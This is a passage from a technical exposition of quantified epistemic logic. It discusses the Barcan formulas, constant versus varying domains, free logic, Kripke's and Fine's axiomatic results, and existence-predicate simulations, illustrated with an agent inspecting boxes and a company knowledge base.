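The restriction blocks the counterexample to CBF by leaving d out. K∀xRed(x) then concerns only the boxes Ann considers, and nothing follows about the one in the cellar. But the owner told her about every box in the building, including any she had never heard of, so if she later finds a box in the dark cellar, she can conclude that it is red before she switches on the light. A quantifier restricted to the boxes she considered beforehand cannot express the knowledge that lets her conclude this. Different agents may also consider different things, which is why Belardinelli and Lomuscio give each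 agent a separate domain.

### Constant domains as an idealisation

A constant domain adds to an agent's evidence, so it is a different idealisation from logical omniscience, which exaggerates her powers of reasoning. An agent who has not noticed a consequence of what she knows could find it by thinking longer. But however long Ann thought about a, b and c, she would not discover whether there was a box in the other part of the warehouse.

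Theorists often deal with logical omniscience by distinguishing implicit from explicit knowledge, and the distinction also bears on constant domains. *Object-Based Unawareness* (Board and Chung 2007) applies the usual clause for K to implicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge of φ also requires the agent to be aware of every individual that a free variable in φ stands for. Suppose the domain is constant and Ann is unaware of d. "Every box is red" has no free variables, so she can know it explicitly. She also knows of d that it is red, but only implicitly. CBF therefore fails for explicit knowledge even though the domain is constant, as the example of the cellar seemed to require.

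Distinguishing implicit from explicit knowledge does not solve the problem with BF. If Ann explicitly knows of each box that it is red, then with a constant domain she implicitly knows that every box is red. Since this sentence mentions no particular box, a lack of awareness does not prevent her from knowing it explicitly too. So she still cannot be unsure whether there is a blue box she has missed.

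Whether this matters depends on what the agent has to decide, and it does matter in a case that Board and Chung discuss. James Iredell, later a US Supreme Court justice, opposed adding a list of rights to the Constitution because the list would suggest that the government could infringe any right not on it. Chung and Fortnow turned this into a game between a legislator, who may write a bill of rights, and a judge, who has to interpret it two hundred years later. The legislator is unsure whether there are rights he is unaware of. For some parameter values, the game has only one equilibrium, in which he leaves out even the rights he is aware of. Adding a clause to protect all unlisted rights does not change this.

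Board and Chung represent the legislator's doubt with two worlds that he cannot tell apart. At the actual world, the only right is freedom of speech. At the other, there is also a right to choose one's own fate. He is aware only of freedom of speech at both worlds, so he does not know whether there is a right he is unaware of. A constant domain would remove the doubt that explains his decision. He would know that there was no such right if the domain at both worlds contained only freedom of speech, and that there was one if it contained both rights.

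This result requires him to be aware of the same things at both worlds. Board and Chung derive the general version from two axioms, that agents know what they are aware of and that they know what they are unaware of, where "know" means implicit knowledge. They see no justification for the second axiom except its resemblance to the first. For an S5 agent, the first axiom is enough. It guarantees that whatever he is aware of at a world, he is also aware of at its alternatives, and because accessibility is symmetric, he is aware of the same things at all of them. So if the domain is constant, no S5 agent who knows what he is aware of can be in the legislator's position. According to Board and Chung, the same difficulty arises for the logic of *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, which includes BF and quantifies over formulas.

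The idealisation is harmless in a card game, where the players know the deck, and in any problem that doesn't depend on whether another individual exists. But it causes problems for the legislator, and for a clerk who has to order a chair for every employee.

### Knowledge ascribed from outside

Belardinelli and Lomuscio defend constant domains in another way. In their models of computer systems, each agent has a local state, which contains the information available to it. A global state combines the local states of all the agents with the state of their environment. An agent cannot tell two global states apart if its local state is the same in both, so it knows whatever is true in every global state compatible with its local state. The person who specifies the system ascribes this knowledge to the agent from outside, and the agent need not have any corresponding thought.

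Individuals neither appear nor disappear in Belardinelli and Lomuscio's basic systems, and the two consider this consistent with the external view of knowledge. They take K∀xφ to mean only that the agent knows of each thing that it is φ. The agent need not explicitly know that everything is φ, or be aware of all these things. K∀xφ therefore requires no more than ∀xKφ, and BF only lets the observer sum up what the agent knows about each individual. De dicto and de re knowledge still differ when ∃ is involved. An agent may know of every computation that it produces some output without knowing of any particular output that a given computation produces it.

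This is a good answer to the complaint that Ann has never thought about the box in the cellar, because people who ascribe knowledge in this way don't claim that she has. It also suits an engineer checking a system with a fixed set of processes. If the same processes exist in every state the system can reach, no process has a local state compatible with a different set of processes.

But the external view doesn't answer the argument against BF. An observer can know that there are exactly three boxes and still truthfully report that Ann's information doesn't rule out a fourth. Likewise, someone who knows that the company has forty-one employees can see that the knowledge base's records are compatible with forty or forty-two. The external view settles who ascribes the knowledge and whether the agent must be able to express it, but K depends on which states are compatible with the agent's information,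 and the view leaves that open.

If K∀xφ were read as ∀xKφ, Ann's local state would no longer determine what she knows. In her two-world model, ∀xK Red(x) is true at u and false at v, although she has the same information at both. Suppose she must ship the boxes if and only if she knows that every box is red. On the proposed reading, she should ship them at u and not at v, but she cannot follow this instruction because she cannot tell the two worlds apart. On the usual reading, K∀xRed(x) is false at both worlds, and she can follow the instruction by waiting until she has searched the whole warehouse.

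Belardinelli and Lomuscio also define systems in which domains change as the system runs, and they note that an agent's local state can then be the same in two global states with different domains. In a special case they consider, an agent's domain is the same whenever its local state is the same. Individuals can still begin and cease to exist in such a system, but the agent always knows what exists because all the states it cannot tell apart have the same domain.

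## Truth and proof when a world lacks an individual

Suppose that Ann has missed the blue box d, so that v is the actual world in her two-world model. She cannot rule out u, where d does not exist, so whether she knows of d that it is blue depends on whether "d is blue" is true at u. The examples so far have counted such sentences as false. Other policies are possible, and they lead to different conclusions about what Ann knows. Under any policy, some laws of quantification have to change, because a variable can now stand for something outside the quantifiers' range. For example, what is true of every box at u need not be true of d.

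### Three policies for absent individuals

Names that denote nothing, such as "Pegasus", raise the same problem. Free logic accommodates them by dropping the requirement that a term denote something in the domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Logic* (2010) distinguishes three kinds by how they treat atomic sentences (a predicate applied to terms) when a term denotes nothing that exists. Each treatment can also be applied to sentences about individuals missing from a world.

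Negative free logic makes all such sentences false. Aristotle likewise held that if Socrates does not exist, "Socrates is well" and "Socrates is sick" are both false. If x stands for d, then Blue(x) is false at u, so Ann does not know of d that it is blue. But ¬Red(x) is true at both worlds, at v because d is blue and at u because d does not exist there. Ann therefore knows of d that it is not red, even though she has no evidence about it. This is less odd than it sounds, since ¬Red(x) means only that it is not the case that x is red. But the result depends on which predicates are basic. If the language had a basic predicate for being a colour other than red, Ann would not know that it applied to d.

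In negative free logic, it is a law that P(x) implies E(x) whenever P is a basic predicate. Agents know the laws of logic, so KP(x) implies KE(x). For example, nobody can know of a thing that it is blue without knowing that it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on actualism discusses the corresponding claim about necessity, called serious actualism, that nothing can have a property at a world without existing there.

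Neutral free logic gives the sentence no truth value. Van Benthem's *'Rolling down the River'* recounts that Prior and Hintikka both took this approach in their early systems. We then need a clause for K that covers sentences with no truth value at some alternative. Since K is a kind of universal quantifier over worlds, the natural clause makes Kφ true if φ is true at every alternative, false if φ is false at at least one, and otherwise neither. Blue(x) is true at v and has no truth value at u, so neither K Blue(x) nor its negation has a truth value at v. We therefore could not truly say that Ann does not know d to be blue, although she has never heard of d.

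Suppose instead that Kφ is false whenever it is not true. We can now report Ann's ignorance, but ¬K¬φ no longer means that φ is true at some alternative. For example, Red(x) is false at v and has no truth value at u. ¬Red(x) is therefore not true at u, so K¬Red(x) is false and ¬K¬Red(x) is true. This means that, for all Ann knows, d is red, even though d is red at none of her alternatives.

The connectives need a decision too. On what logicians call the weak tables, a compound sentence has no truth value if any of its parts lacks one. On the strong tables, a conditional is true if its antecedent is false or its consequent is true, whatever the status of the other part. In the earlier example, Ann knew of the red box in the cellar that it was red if it existed. At an alternative without that box, "it exists" is false and "it is red" has no truth value. The conditional is true there on the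 strong tables but has no truth value on the weak ones, which would deprive Ann of even her conditional knowledge. (E(x) itself must always be true or false, as it is in the Encyclopedia's neutral systems, or there would be no saying that the box was missing.)

Validity can also be defined in two ways, since a law could be required to be always true or only never false. The classical law ∀xP(x) → P(y) is never false on either set of tables, but it is not always true. Hodes, in *Individual-Actualism and Three-Valued Modal Logics, Part 2*, defines two classes, theorems and weak theorems. Supervaluation avoids some of these problems by filling the gaps in every possible way and counting a sentence as true if it is true each time. "d is blue or d is not blue" is then true at u again. But P(y) now entails ∃xP(x) although the conditional P(y) → ∃xP(x) is not a logical truth, so an agent who knows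 every logical truth need not know that conditional.

Positive free logic allows some of these sentences to be true. In the version Kripke adopted in 1963, each predicate has an extension at each world, drawn from the whole outer domain, so each of these sentences is either true or false. Ann's model must then specify whether d counts as blue at u. If it does, Ann knows of d that it is blue but not that it exists, which makes little sense for boxes. It makes more sense for some other predicates. Suppose each world's domain contains the people alive there, and Ann's cousin, the last surviving native of a small island, is missing at sea. Ann knows of him that he was born on the island, but she doesn't know that he is alive or that any living person was born there. Negative free logic excludes this combination if "born on the island" is a basic predicate, because P(x) → ∃yP(y) is then a theorem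 and Ann knows it.

The table compares the policies for d when v is actual, using the natural clause for K in the neutral case.

| Policy | Blue(x) at u | K Blue(x) at v | K¬Red(x) at v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always false | false | false | true |
| No truth value | none | none | none |
| Extension over the outer domain | as the model stipulates | true if d counts as blue at u | true if d does not count as red at u |

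KE(x) is false at v on all three policies, so on each of them Ann does not know of d that it exists. The third policy is the most flexible. It includes the first as a special case, since one can require a predicate to apply only to things that exist at the world in question, and one can require this of "blue" but not of "born on the island". It also leaves the logic of "not", "and" and K unchanged. According to van Benthem, consistent logics for the truth-value gaps of Prior and Hintikka had to modify either propositional modal logic or the standard quantifier rules.

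*Quantified Modal Logic* lists another strategy, avoidance, which excludes assignments on which a variable stands for something absent. Growing domains do this in Wang's logic, but they also rule out the case of the box that Ann has missed.

### Identity and the absent box

The choice matters most for the identity predicate. *Completeness and Complexity*, a chapter of the textbook *Reasoning about Knowledge*, covers this in Exercise 3.40, which presents three ways of letting domains differ and a problem with each.

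The first version combines varying domains with the policy of negative free logic, and applies that policy to x = y too. The formula ∀x(x = x) is then valid, because at each world the quantifier ranges only over things that exist there. But x = x is not valid, since it is false at u when x stands for d. This departs from ordinary first-order logic, where a formula is valid if and only if its universal closure is valid. ∀xK(x = x) also fails. At v, one value of x is d, and d = d is false at u, which Ann cannot rule out, so she does not know of d that it is identical to itself. The exercise calls the failure of x = x undesirable and adds that most researchers have rejected this semantics as a general solution because of such results.

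The problem is that identity has acquired a second meaning. Under this policy, x = x is true at a world exactly when x exists there, and the equivalence of x = x and E(x) is a theorem of negative free logic. The formula ∀xK(x = x) therefore expresses known existence, ∀xKE(x). Ann lacks the information that there is such a box, although the formula makes this look like a trivial piece of knowledge. The Encyclopedia mentions a similar complaint by Shapiro and Weir. Some philosophers of mathematics want their logic to presuppose nothing about what exists, and an identity sign that implies existence defeats that purpose.

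The second version makes x = y true whenever x and y stand for the same individual, whether or not it exists at the world. Then x = x and ∀xK(x = x) are valid, but ∃y(x = y) and ∀xK∃y(x = y) are not. In Ann's model, ∃y(x = y) is false of d at u, so she does not know of d, a box that exists at v, that it is identical to something.

The two results that the exercise treats as remaining problems are not equally serious. ∀xK∃y(x = y) expresses known existence explicitly, and it must fail if Ann has missed a box. Classical logic makes ∃y(x = y) a logical truth, which an idealised agent would know, only because it confines the values of x to the domain. Once x can stand for something that exists at some worlds and not at others, whether x exists is a question of fact that Ann cannot settle by reasoning alone. She still knows the logical truth ∀x∃y(x = y), since K∀x∃y(x = y) is valid.

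The failure of ∃y(x = y) does complicate proofs. A formula with a free variable can fail while its universally quantified counterpart is valid, so "x is φ" no longer follows from "everything is φ".

In the third version, quantifiers range over the outer domain at every world. This makes all the formulas in question valid, but, as noted in the exercise, it also makes the semantics equivalent to one with the same domain everywhere. "Every box is red" becomes false at u because of a box that does not exist at u. ∃y(y = x) is true of d at both worlds, so a separate predicate would be needed to express that d exists at only one of them.

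No further change to the treatment of identity would meet every demand in the exercise and still let Ann miss a box. If x = x is valid, and x = x implies that x exists, then E(x) is valid. The Encyclopedia shows that combining the axioms of positive and negative free logic in this way restores all of classical logic, including unrestricted instantiation.

### Deriving the Barcan formulas

Instantiation is the law ∀xφ → φ, where the x in the second φ is free. Another variable or a name can also replace that x. Instantiation yields CBF when combined with three rules that hardly anyone questions: agents know all theorems; K(φ → ψ) implies Kφ → Kψ; and, by generalisation, if ψ → φ is a theorem and x is not free in ψ, then ψ → ∀xφ is a theorem.

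1. ∀xφ → φ, by instantiation.
2. K(∀xφ → φ), because agents know all theorems.
3. K∀xφ → Kφ, from line 2.
4. K∀xφ → ∀xKφ, by generalisation, since x is not free in K∀xφ.

Known existence follows from CBF. ∀xE(x) is a theorem, so K∀xE(x) is too, and CBF turns it into ∀xKE(x). *Quantified Modal Logic* also gives a proof that does not use CBF. It infers ∃y(x = y) from x = x, then K∃y(x = y), and then ∀xK∃y(x = y). The conclusion of both proofs is that Ann knows of every box that it exists, and neither proof has a premise about where she has looked.

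Her model shows where the first proof goes wrong. Let φ be E(x) and let x stand for d. Everything in the domain of u exists at u, but d does not, so line 1 is false there. At v, line 1 is true of d, but Ann cannot rule out u, so line 2 is false at v.

BF also requires a principle about knowledge. Prior deduced BF in S5, and Menzel's *Proof of the Barcan Formula in SQML* (2014) gives the proof in nearly the following form, with "necessarily" in place of K.

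| Line | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∀xKφ → Kφ | instantiation |
| 2 | K(∀xKφ → Kφ) | agents know all theorems |
| 3 | ¬K¬∀xKφ → ¬K¬Kφ | line 2 |
| 4 | ¬K¬Kφ → φ | S5 |
| 5 | ¬K¬∀xKφ → φ | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | ¬K¬∀xKφ → ∀xφ | generalisation |
| 7 | K¬K¬∀xKφ → K∀xφ | line 6, which agents know |
| 8 | ∀xKφ → K¬K¬∀xKφ | S5 |
| 9 | ∀xKφ → K∀xφ | lines 7 and 8 |

Line 3 holds because an agent who knows a conditional and cannot rule out its antecedent cannot rule out its consequent either. Lines 4 and 8 come from the principle that corresponds to symmetry, ψ → K¬K¬ψ. Line 8 is an instance of it, and line 4 is the contrapositive of the instance for ¬φ. The proof uses no other part of S5, which fits the earlier result that BF is valid on a frame with a symmetric relation if and only if CBF is.

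To test the proof, suppose that u is actual and let φ be Red(x). As before, ∀xK Red(x) is true at u. But K Red(x) is false at u when x stands for d, because d is blue at v. Line 1 is therefore false for that value of x. By line 6 the mistake no longer depends on the value of x. At v, Ann cannot rule out that each box is one she knows to be red, as is the case at u, but not every box at v is red.

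### Proving existence first

Free logic replaces the faulty law with a restricted one:

∀xφ → (E(x) → φ)

If everything is φ and x exists, then x is φ. This is true at every world whatever x stands for. Putting it in place of line 1 in the proof of CBF gives K∀xφ → K(E(x) → φ), and therefore K∀xφ → (KE(x) → Kφ). Generalisation then yields:

K∀xφ → ∀x(KE(x) → Kφ)

If an agent knows that everything is φ, free logic lets us infer that she knows φ of each thing she knows to exist, but not of each thing that exists. Free logic has ∀xE(x) as a theorem, so we can drop a premise E(x) for things that exist, but the premise here is KE(x). For the red box, E(x) means that the box is in the cellar, while KE(x) means that Ann knows it is there.

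In the proof of BF, line 1 becomes (∀xKφ ∧ E(x)) → Kφ. To reach ¬K¬Kφ, it is no longer enough that the agent cannot rule out ∀xKφ. There must be a single alternative at which ∀xKφ is true and x exists. At v, Ann cannot rule out u, where she knows each box to be red, and she cannot rule out v, where d exists. But neither world meets both conditions. If she knew that d existed, it would exist at all her alternatives, including u, and the proof could continue. So the most that one can derive in place of line 6 is this:

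¬K¬∀xKφ → ∀x(KE(x) → φ)

Both proofs stop because KE(x) is missing. Adding known existence as an axiom therefore restores CBF. In S5 it also restores BF, which is the proof-theoretic counterpart of the collapse of growing domains.

The classical proof that agents know true identities between variables still works in positive free logic, because it never instantiates a quantifier. If x = y, then whatever is true of x is true of y, and since the agent knows that x = x, she knows that x = y. The proof fails in negative free logic, where x = x is not a theorem. In S5, a similar argument shows that if x ≠ y, the agent knows that x ≠ y. So at v, Ann knows of d and a that they are different, but she does not know that d exists.

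For names, the restricted law is ∀xφ → (E(t) → φ(t)), where φ(t) is φ with t in place of x. It is safe only if t is rigid or φ does not contain K. In the earlier example, Alice knew that the president was tall, but there was no one whom she knew to be tall. If φ is "Alice does not know x to be tall" and t is "the president", then ∀xφ and E(t) are true, but φ(t) is false.

### Kripke's closed formulas

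Kripke blocked the same proofs without adding E(x). He accepted line 1 of the proof of CBF and objected to line 2. As *Quantified Modal Logic* quotes him, a theorem with a free variable is short for the same formula with a universal quantifier in front. Line 1 thus means ∀y(∀xφ(x) → φ(y)), which is true at every world. Since agents know all theorems, this gives

K∀y(∀xφ(x) → φ(y)).

But line 2, read in the same way, means

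∀yK(∀xφ(x) → φ(y)).

Getting from the first of these to the second requires an instance of CBF, so the proof assumes what it is meant to prove. The proof of BF has the same flaw at its second line. To prevent this confusion, Kripke followed Quine in allowing only closed formulas, those without free variables, as theorems.

Menzel (2014), in *Kripke's Quantified Modal Logic (KQML)*, presents a version of the system. A closure of a formula is formed by prefixing universal quantifiers and copies of K, in any order, until no variable is free. Every axiom is a closure, and the only rule is modus ponens. The instantiation axiom is ∀y(∀xφ(x) → φ(y)) and its closures, where the quantifier ∀y restricts y to existing individuals, as the premise E(y) does in free logic. Agents still know all theorems. Goldblatt and Hodkinson note that the rule for inferring Kφ from a theorem φ is derivable, and it causes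 no problems because theorems have no free variables.

Every law of classical logic that contains no free variables or names still holds at each world, because the quantifiers there range over an ordinary domain. If a world may be empty, the inference from "everything is φ" to "something is φ" is no longer valid.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the blocked proofs work again if a constant (a name) replaces the free variable. "If everything is red, then Smith is red" has no free variables, so the ban on open formulas does not exclude it, and agents would know it if it were an axiom. Kripke's language therefore has no constants. This is a heavy restriction for a logic of knowledge, which may have to represent a clerk who wonders whether "Smith" and "Smythe" name the same employee. Free logic keeps both names and requires only proof that their bearers exist, so it is the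 better choice for such cases.

Fitting (2019), in *De Re, De Dicto, and Binding Modalities*, keeps classical instantiation and changes K instead. A free variable after K is ambiguous. It can stand for an individual picked at the actual world and followed to the alternatives, or it can range afresh over whatever exists at each alternative. Fitting attaches to K a list of the variables to read in the first way. In Ann's model with v actual, K{x}E(x) is false, because d does not exist at u. K{ }E(x), with an empty list, is true, because at each alternative everything there exists. Agents know ∀xφ(x) → φ(y) as long as y is not on the list, and this restriction blocks the proof of CBF. Allowing every step from K{ }φ to K{y}φ, and likewise for longer lists, amounts to adding CBF.

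### Fine's correction

Kripke also claimed that his axioms were complete, meaning that they proved every formula valid in his models. Twenty years later, Fine (1983), in *The permutation principle in quantificational logic*, found a gap. Consider the principle that two universal quantifiers can change places:

∀x∀yφ → ∀y∀xφ

In Kripke's models, swapping two adjacent universal quantifiers never changes whether a formula is true, because both quantifiers range over the domain of the same world. But Fine showed that this principle does not follow from Kripke's axioms for the quantifiers. Everything provable in the system was still valid, so the remedy was to add the principle as another axiom.

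In classical logic, the proof that ∀x∀yφ implies ∀y∀xφ is short. One instantiates ∀x∀yφ twice to get φ, then generalises first over x and then over y. In Kripke's system, the second instantiation must be universally quantified, as ∀x∀y(∀yφ → φ), and the form of the axiom puts the quantifier for y on the inside. Deriving ∀y∀xφ requires ∀y∀x(∀yφ → φ) instead, but exchanging the quantifiers is what the proof is supposed to justify. Free logic avoids this difficulty because E(x) and E(y) are ordinary premises, which one can discharge in either order.

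The gap is easy to overlook because small examples, such as the four boxes, cannot reveal it. Goldblatt and Hodkinson found a model in which Kripke's other quantifier axioms hold but the permutation principle fails. In models of this kind, only some sets of worlds count as propositions, and ∀xφ expresses the weakest proposition that implies φ of each individual wherever that individual exists. That proposition can be stronger than the conjunction of all those claims, and then the order of the quantifiers can matter. Their counterexample has a world for every rational number, and the only individual at each world is that number. They also prove that the principle holds in any such model with finitely many worlds or finitely many individuals.

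BF and CBF are both valid in the counterexample, so adding them to Kripke's axioms would not have closed the gap, but adding identity does. One can then define E(y) as ∃x(x = y), and the law that identical things share their properties yields the restricted instantiation of free logic, with the outer quantifiers in any order. An epistemic logic that defines existence this way can therefore prove the permutation principle without an extra axiom.

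## Simulating varying domains with an existence predicate

Another way to handle varying domains is to keep a constant domain and add a predicate that marks which individuals exist at each world. "Every box is red" then becomes "every box that exists is red". This approach keeps the classical laws of quantification, which free logic and Kripke's closed formulas both change. Given one small condition, sentences restricted by the predicate obey exactly the laws of varying-domain logic, which raises the question whether the two semantics differ only in notation.

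### Relativised sentences

In a constant-domain model, ∃y(y = x) is true of every individual at every world, so it cannot distinguish what exists at one world from what exists at another. Here E must therefore be a basic predicate, like "red", and each model specifies what it applies to at each world. Relativising a formula φ to E means restricting all its quantifiers to the things E applies to. The rules for the relativised formula, φᴱ, are these:

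- An atomic formula stays as it is.
- Negation, conjunction and K stay in place, so (Kφ)ᴱ is Kφᴱ.
- (∀xφ)ᴱ is ∀x(E(x) → φᴱ).
- (∃xφ)ᴱ is ∃x(E(x) ∧ φᴱ).

For example, K∀xRed(x) becomes K∀x(E(x) → Red(x)), with E inside the scope of K, while ∀xK Red(x) becomes ∀x(E(x) → K Red(x)), with E outside it. The varying-domain definition of existence, ∃y(y = x), becomes ∃y(E(y) ∧ y = x), which is equivalent to E(x). Known existence therefore becomes ∀x(E(x) → KE(x)).

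### Matching the models

Fitting and Richard Mendelsohn's textbook *First-Order Modal Logic* (1998) states that a sentence without E is valid over varying domains if and only if its relativised form is valid over constant ones. They proved that the original is valid if the relativised form is, and left the other half to the reader. Michalczenia (2022), in *First-Order Modal Semantics and Existence Predicate*, found that the other half is false. The sentence ∃x(Red(x) ∨ ¬Red(x)) is valid over varying domains, because every world contains something and each thing is either red or not. Its relativised form, ∃x(E(x) ∧ (Red(x) ∨ ¬Red(x))), is false at any world where E applies to nothing. Fitting already knew of the error and suggested requiring E to apply to something at every world. With that condition the theorem holds:

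A sentence φ that does not contain E is valid over varying-domain models if and only if φᴱ is true at every world of every constant-domain model in which E is nowhere empty.

The condition is unnecessary if the varying-domain semantics allows empty worlds. Both kinds of model must also treat atomic sentences alike. In Michalczenia's models, a predicate may apply at a world to individuals that do not exist there. To count all atomic sentences about such individuals as false instead, one must use only constant-domain models in which no predicate applies to anything outside E, and read x = y as E(x) ∧ x = y.

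The proof turns a varying-domain countermodel to φ into a constant-domain countermodel to φᴱ. Suppose φ is false at a world w of some varying-domain model. The new model has the same worlds, accessibility relation and predicate extensions, but every world has the outer domain, and E applies at each world to the members of its old domain. A formula has the same truth value in the old model as its relativised form has in the new one, at every world and under every assignment. This is immediate for atomic formulas. It carries over to negations and conjunctions from their parts, and to formulas that begin with K because the worlds and the accessibility relation are the same. A universal quantifier covers more individuals in the new model, but E(x) → φᴱ is true of the additional ones because E is false of them. So φᴱ is false at w in the new model.

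For the other half, suppose φᴱ is false at w in a constant-domain model where E is nowhere empty. Let the domain of each world be the set of things E applies to there. By the same reasoning, φ is false at w in the resulting model. This model omits any individual to which E applies at no world. The omission makes no difference to sentences, because the quantifiers in φᴱ are restricted to E, but a free variable might have denoted such an individual. To cover formulas with free variables, Michalczenia adds an isolated world where everything exists. This world is not accessible even from itself, so adding it to an S5 model makes the model no longer S5. Sentences do not need the extra world, and without it neither construction changes the accessibility relation. The theorem for sentences therefore holds for S5 and for any other class of models defined by a condition on accessibility.

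### The Barcan formula, relativised

With Red(x) for φ, the relativised form of BF is:

∀x(E(x) → K Red(x)) → K∀x(E(x) → Red(x))

A countermodel must make the formula false at some world w, so the antecedent must be true there and the consequent false. For the consequent to be false, some individual d must exist at an alternative v and not be red there. For the antecedent to be true, the agent must know of everything that exists at w that it is red. So d cannot exist at w, because the agent would then know it to be red, and it would be red at v. But E cannot be empty at w, so some other individual b exists there, and b must be red at both worlds. These conditions leave open whether b exists at v. Suppose it does, and let each world be accessible from itself and from the other.

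| | World w | World v |
|---|---|---|
| Constant domain | b, d | b, d |
| E applies to | b | b, d |
| Red applies to | b | b |

The second row gives the domains of the matching varying-domain model, {b} at w and {b, d} at v. This is Ann's situation with one inspected box instead of three. If E were allowed to be empty at a world, d alone would be enough to refute the formula, but the matching model would then have a world with an empty domain.

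The domain in the table is constant, so BF itself is still valid. One of its instances looks very similar to the relativised formula:

∀xK(E(x) → Red(x)) → K∀x(E(x) → Red(x))

The antecedent of this instance of BF is false at w, because d exists at v and is not red there. For the antecedent to be true, Ann must know of every box, even one that does not exist, that it is red if it exists. Inspecting the existing boxes cannot give her that knowledge, so this instance does not justify the step from her inspections to "every box is red".

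The relativised form of CBF fails at v, for the same reason that CBF failed at v in Ann's original model.

### A predicate for employees

*Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) uses a company's knowledge base as an example of an agent that may not know the domain. A constant-domain model can still represent this ignorance if its domain consists of people and the predicate "Employee" serves as the existence predicate E.

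Suppose there are records of forty employees, and the only other people in the domain are Jones and Khan, whom the company may or may not employ. The knowledge base cannot tell these four worlds apart:

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded employees | none | Jones | Khan | Jones and Khan |
| Number of employees | 40 | 41 | 41 | 42 |
| Number of people | 42 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

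If World 2 is actual, there are exactly forty-one employees, but the knowledge base does not know this, nor does it know of Jones that she is one of them. Suppose instead that World 1 is actual, and that the forty people on record have chairs in all four worlds while Jones and Khan have none. Then ∀x(Employee(x) → K Chair(x)) is true, because each employee is on record and the knowledge base knows that everyone on record has a chair. But K∀x(Employee(x) → Chair(x)) is false, because for all the knowledge base knows, there is an employee without a chair. A clerk who relies on it therefore cannot be sure that there are enough chairs.

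The predicate "employee" is easier to use than an existence predicate. When an existence predicate is applied to boxes, the modeller has to decide whether a box that does not exist at a world is blue there. But Jones has a height and an address whether or not the company employs her, so the modeller needs no special rule for atomic sentences about people outside the company.

The knowledge base still knows exactly who is in the domain, so it knows that there are forty-two people and therefore at most forty-two employees. This is reasonable if Jones and Khan are the only other people who applied for a job. But if any resident of the city might be on the payroll, the domain must include all the residents, and the knowledge base then counts as knowing the city's exact population. An infinite domain, with worlds for every number of employees from forty upwards, removes the upper limit on employees,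 but then the knowledge base knows that there are infinitely many people.

### Is the choice only notation?

Fitting notes that each semantics can simulate the other. Varying-domain logic simulates constant domains by assuming that ∀xKE(x) and ¬K¬E(x) → E(x) hold at every world. Constant-domain logic simulates varying domains by relativising quantifiers to the existence predicate E. He concludes that the distinction is about a "manner of speaking", and that logicians can use whichever semantics is simpler.

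The simulation also accounts for the laws of free logic. Classical instantiation, applied to E(x) → φ(x), yields ∀x(E(x) → φ(x)) → (E(y) → φ(y)), which is the relativised form of free logic's restricted instantiation law. Each premise E(y) that a free logician has to prove is thus the antecedent of an ordinary conditional. The permutation principle, which could not be proved from Kripke's axioms, is also provable here, because classical logic lets us swap two adjacent universal quantifiers together with their conditions.

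The constant-domain language with E can express everything the varying-domain language can, and more. Suppose a varying-domain model has two worlds, neither accessible from the other, with Ann's three boxes at the first and only d at the second. Giving both worlds the outer domain makes ∃x¬E(x) true at the first world, because d does not exist there. Deleting the second world before doing this makes ∃x¬E(x) false at the first. But the deletion does not change the truth value of any varying-domain sentence at the first world, since those sentences depend only on worlds reachable from it. Therefore, no varying-domain sentence is equivalent to ∃x¬E(x).

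Unrestricted sentences like this one are the best reason to think the choice is more than notation. Their quantifiers satisfy both BF and CBF, so if the constant domain is a, b, c and d, Ann knows even at u that there are exactly four things. Anyone using the simulation must fix in advance a domain containing every individual that could turn up, and every agent then knows exactly what is in it.

The first part of this complaint applies to varying domains too. Someone has to put d in the domain of v before Ann can consider a fourth box possible. If no world has five boxes, she knows that there are at most four under either semantics.

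The second part depends on what the unrestricted sentences are for. If they are only steps in a calculation, Ann's supposed knowledge that there are four things is a by-product of the method, and the theorem guarantees that it does not affect relativised sentences about what exists. If they are meant to describe her information, they describe it wrongly, because she has no information about how many things there are in the wider sense. *Semantics for Modal Predicate Logic* makes a similar point about the philosopher Alexius Meinong, who held that people searching for a golden mountain are searching for something, though it does not exist. Even if "there is" covers non-existent objects, one can be unsure how many objects there are, and representing this uncertainty would again require different domains at different worlds.

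The same chapter considers a possibilist reading, on which quantifiers range over everything that exists at some world. The only assumption behind the constant domain is then that this total does not vary. But modal logic normally describes worlds from the inside, with access to other worlds only through operators such as K, and possibilist quantifiers bypass this restriction. In the example with d at an inaccessible world, ∃x¬E(x) is true at Ann's world because of a world she can rule out. Since she knows this sentence at every world reachable from her own, her knowledge depends on a situation unrelated to her evidence.

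If we relativise every quantifier to the existence predicate and work with a single fixed model, the choice between constant and varying domains is a matter of notation. It matters more when agents are supposed to know sentences with unrestricted quantifiers, or when an update introduces an individual that was not already in the constant domain.

### Necessitism and contingentism

Metaphysicians disagree about constant domains when the operator means "necessarily". They are especially concerned with merely possible individuals, which do not exist but could have, such as a child Wittgenstein never had. Popescu, in *Metaphysical Views on Quantified Modal Logic*, distinguishes two debates. Possibilists hold that there are merely possible individuals, while actualists hold that there are only actual ones. Necessitists hold, in Timothy Williamson's words, that "necessarily, everything is necessarily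 something", while contingentists hold that some things could have failed to be anything at all.

A constant domain does not by itself settle either debate. According to Popescu, Max Cresswell distinguishes two cases. If the quantifiers range over non-existent things as well as existing ones, nothing follows about whether anything exists necessarily. If they range only over what exists at each world, and the same things exist at all accessible worlds, then everything exists necessarily.

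Bernard Linsky and Edward Zalta (1994) defended what they called the simplest quantified modal logic. Bennett describes it as basically a version of quantified K (the modal system with no conditions on accessibility) whose quantifiers range over a fixed domain. It keeps classical instantiation and both Barcan formulas. It implies that if there could have been a talking donkey, there is something that could have been one. No actual donkey seems a good candidate, so Linsky and Zalta say that this thing exists but is not concrete, although it could have been. Williamson likewise accepts non-concrete things that could have been concrete. Popescu (2016), in *Proxies and Necessary Existents*, explains that this requires a new classification, in which non-concrete things are not always abstract. A loaf of bread is contingently concrete, an abstract object such as a number is necessarily non-concrete,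 and the possible donkey is contingently non-concrete.

If E is read as "concrete", relativisation translates one side's language into the other's. When a contingentist says that a loaf might not have existed, a necessitist can agree that it might not have been concrete. They still disagree about whether the loaf would have been something if it had not been concrete.

In *An Axiom Forestalling Modal Collapse and its Application (in Object Theory)*, Zalta later pointed out that the fixed-domain logic does not require any contingently non-concrete objects, because a model can have only one world, and then nothing in it is contingent. He therefore defends an additional axiom that forces the domain to contain such objects, which requires more than one world. The simplicity of the logic therefore supports a fixed domain but does not show what the domain contains.

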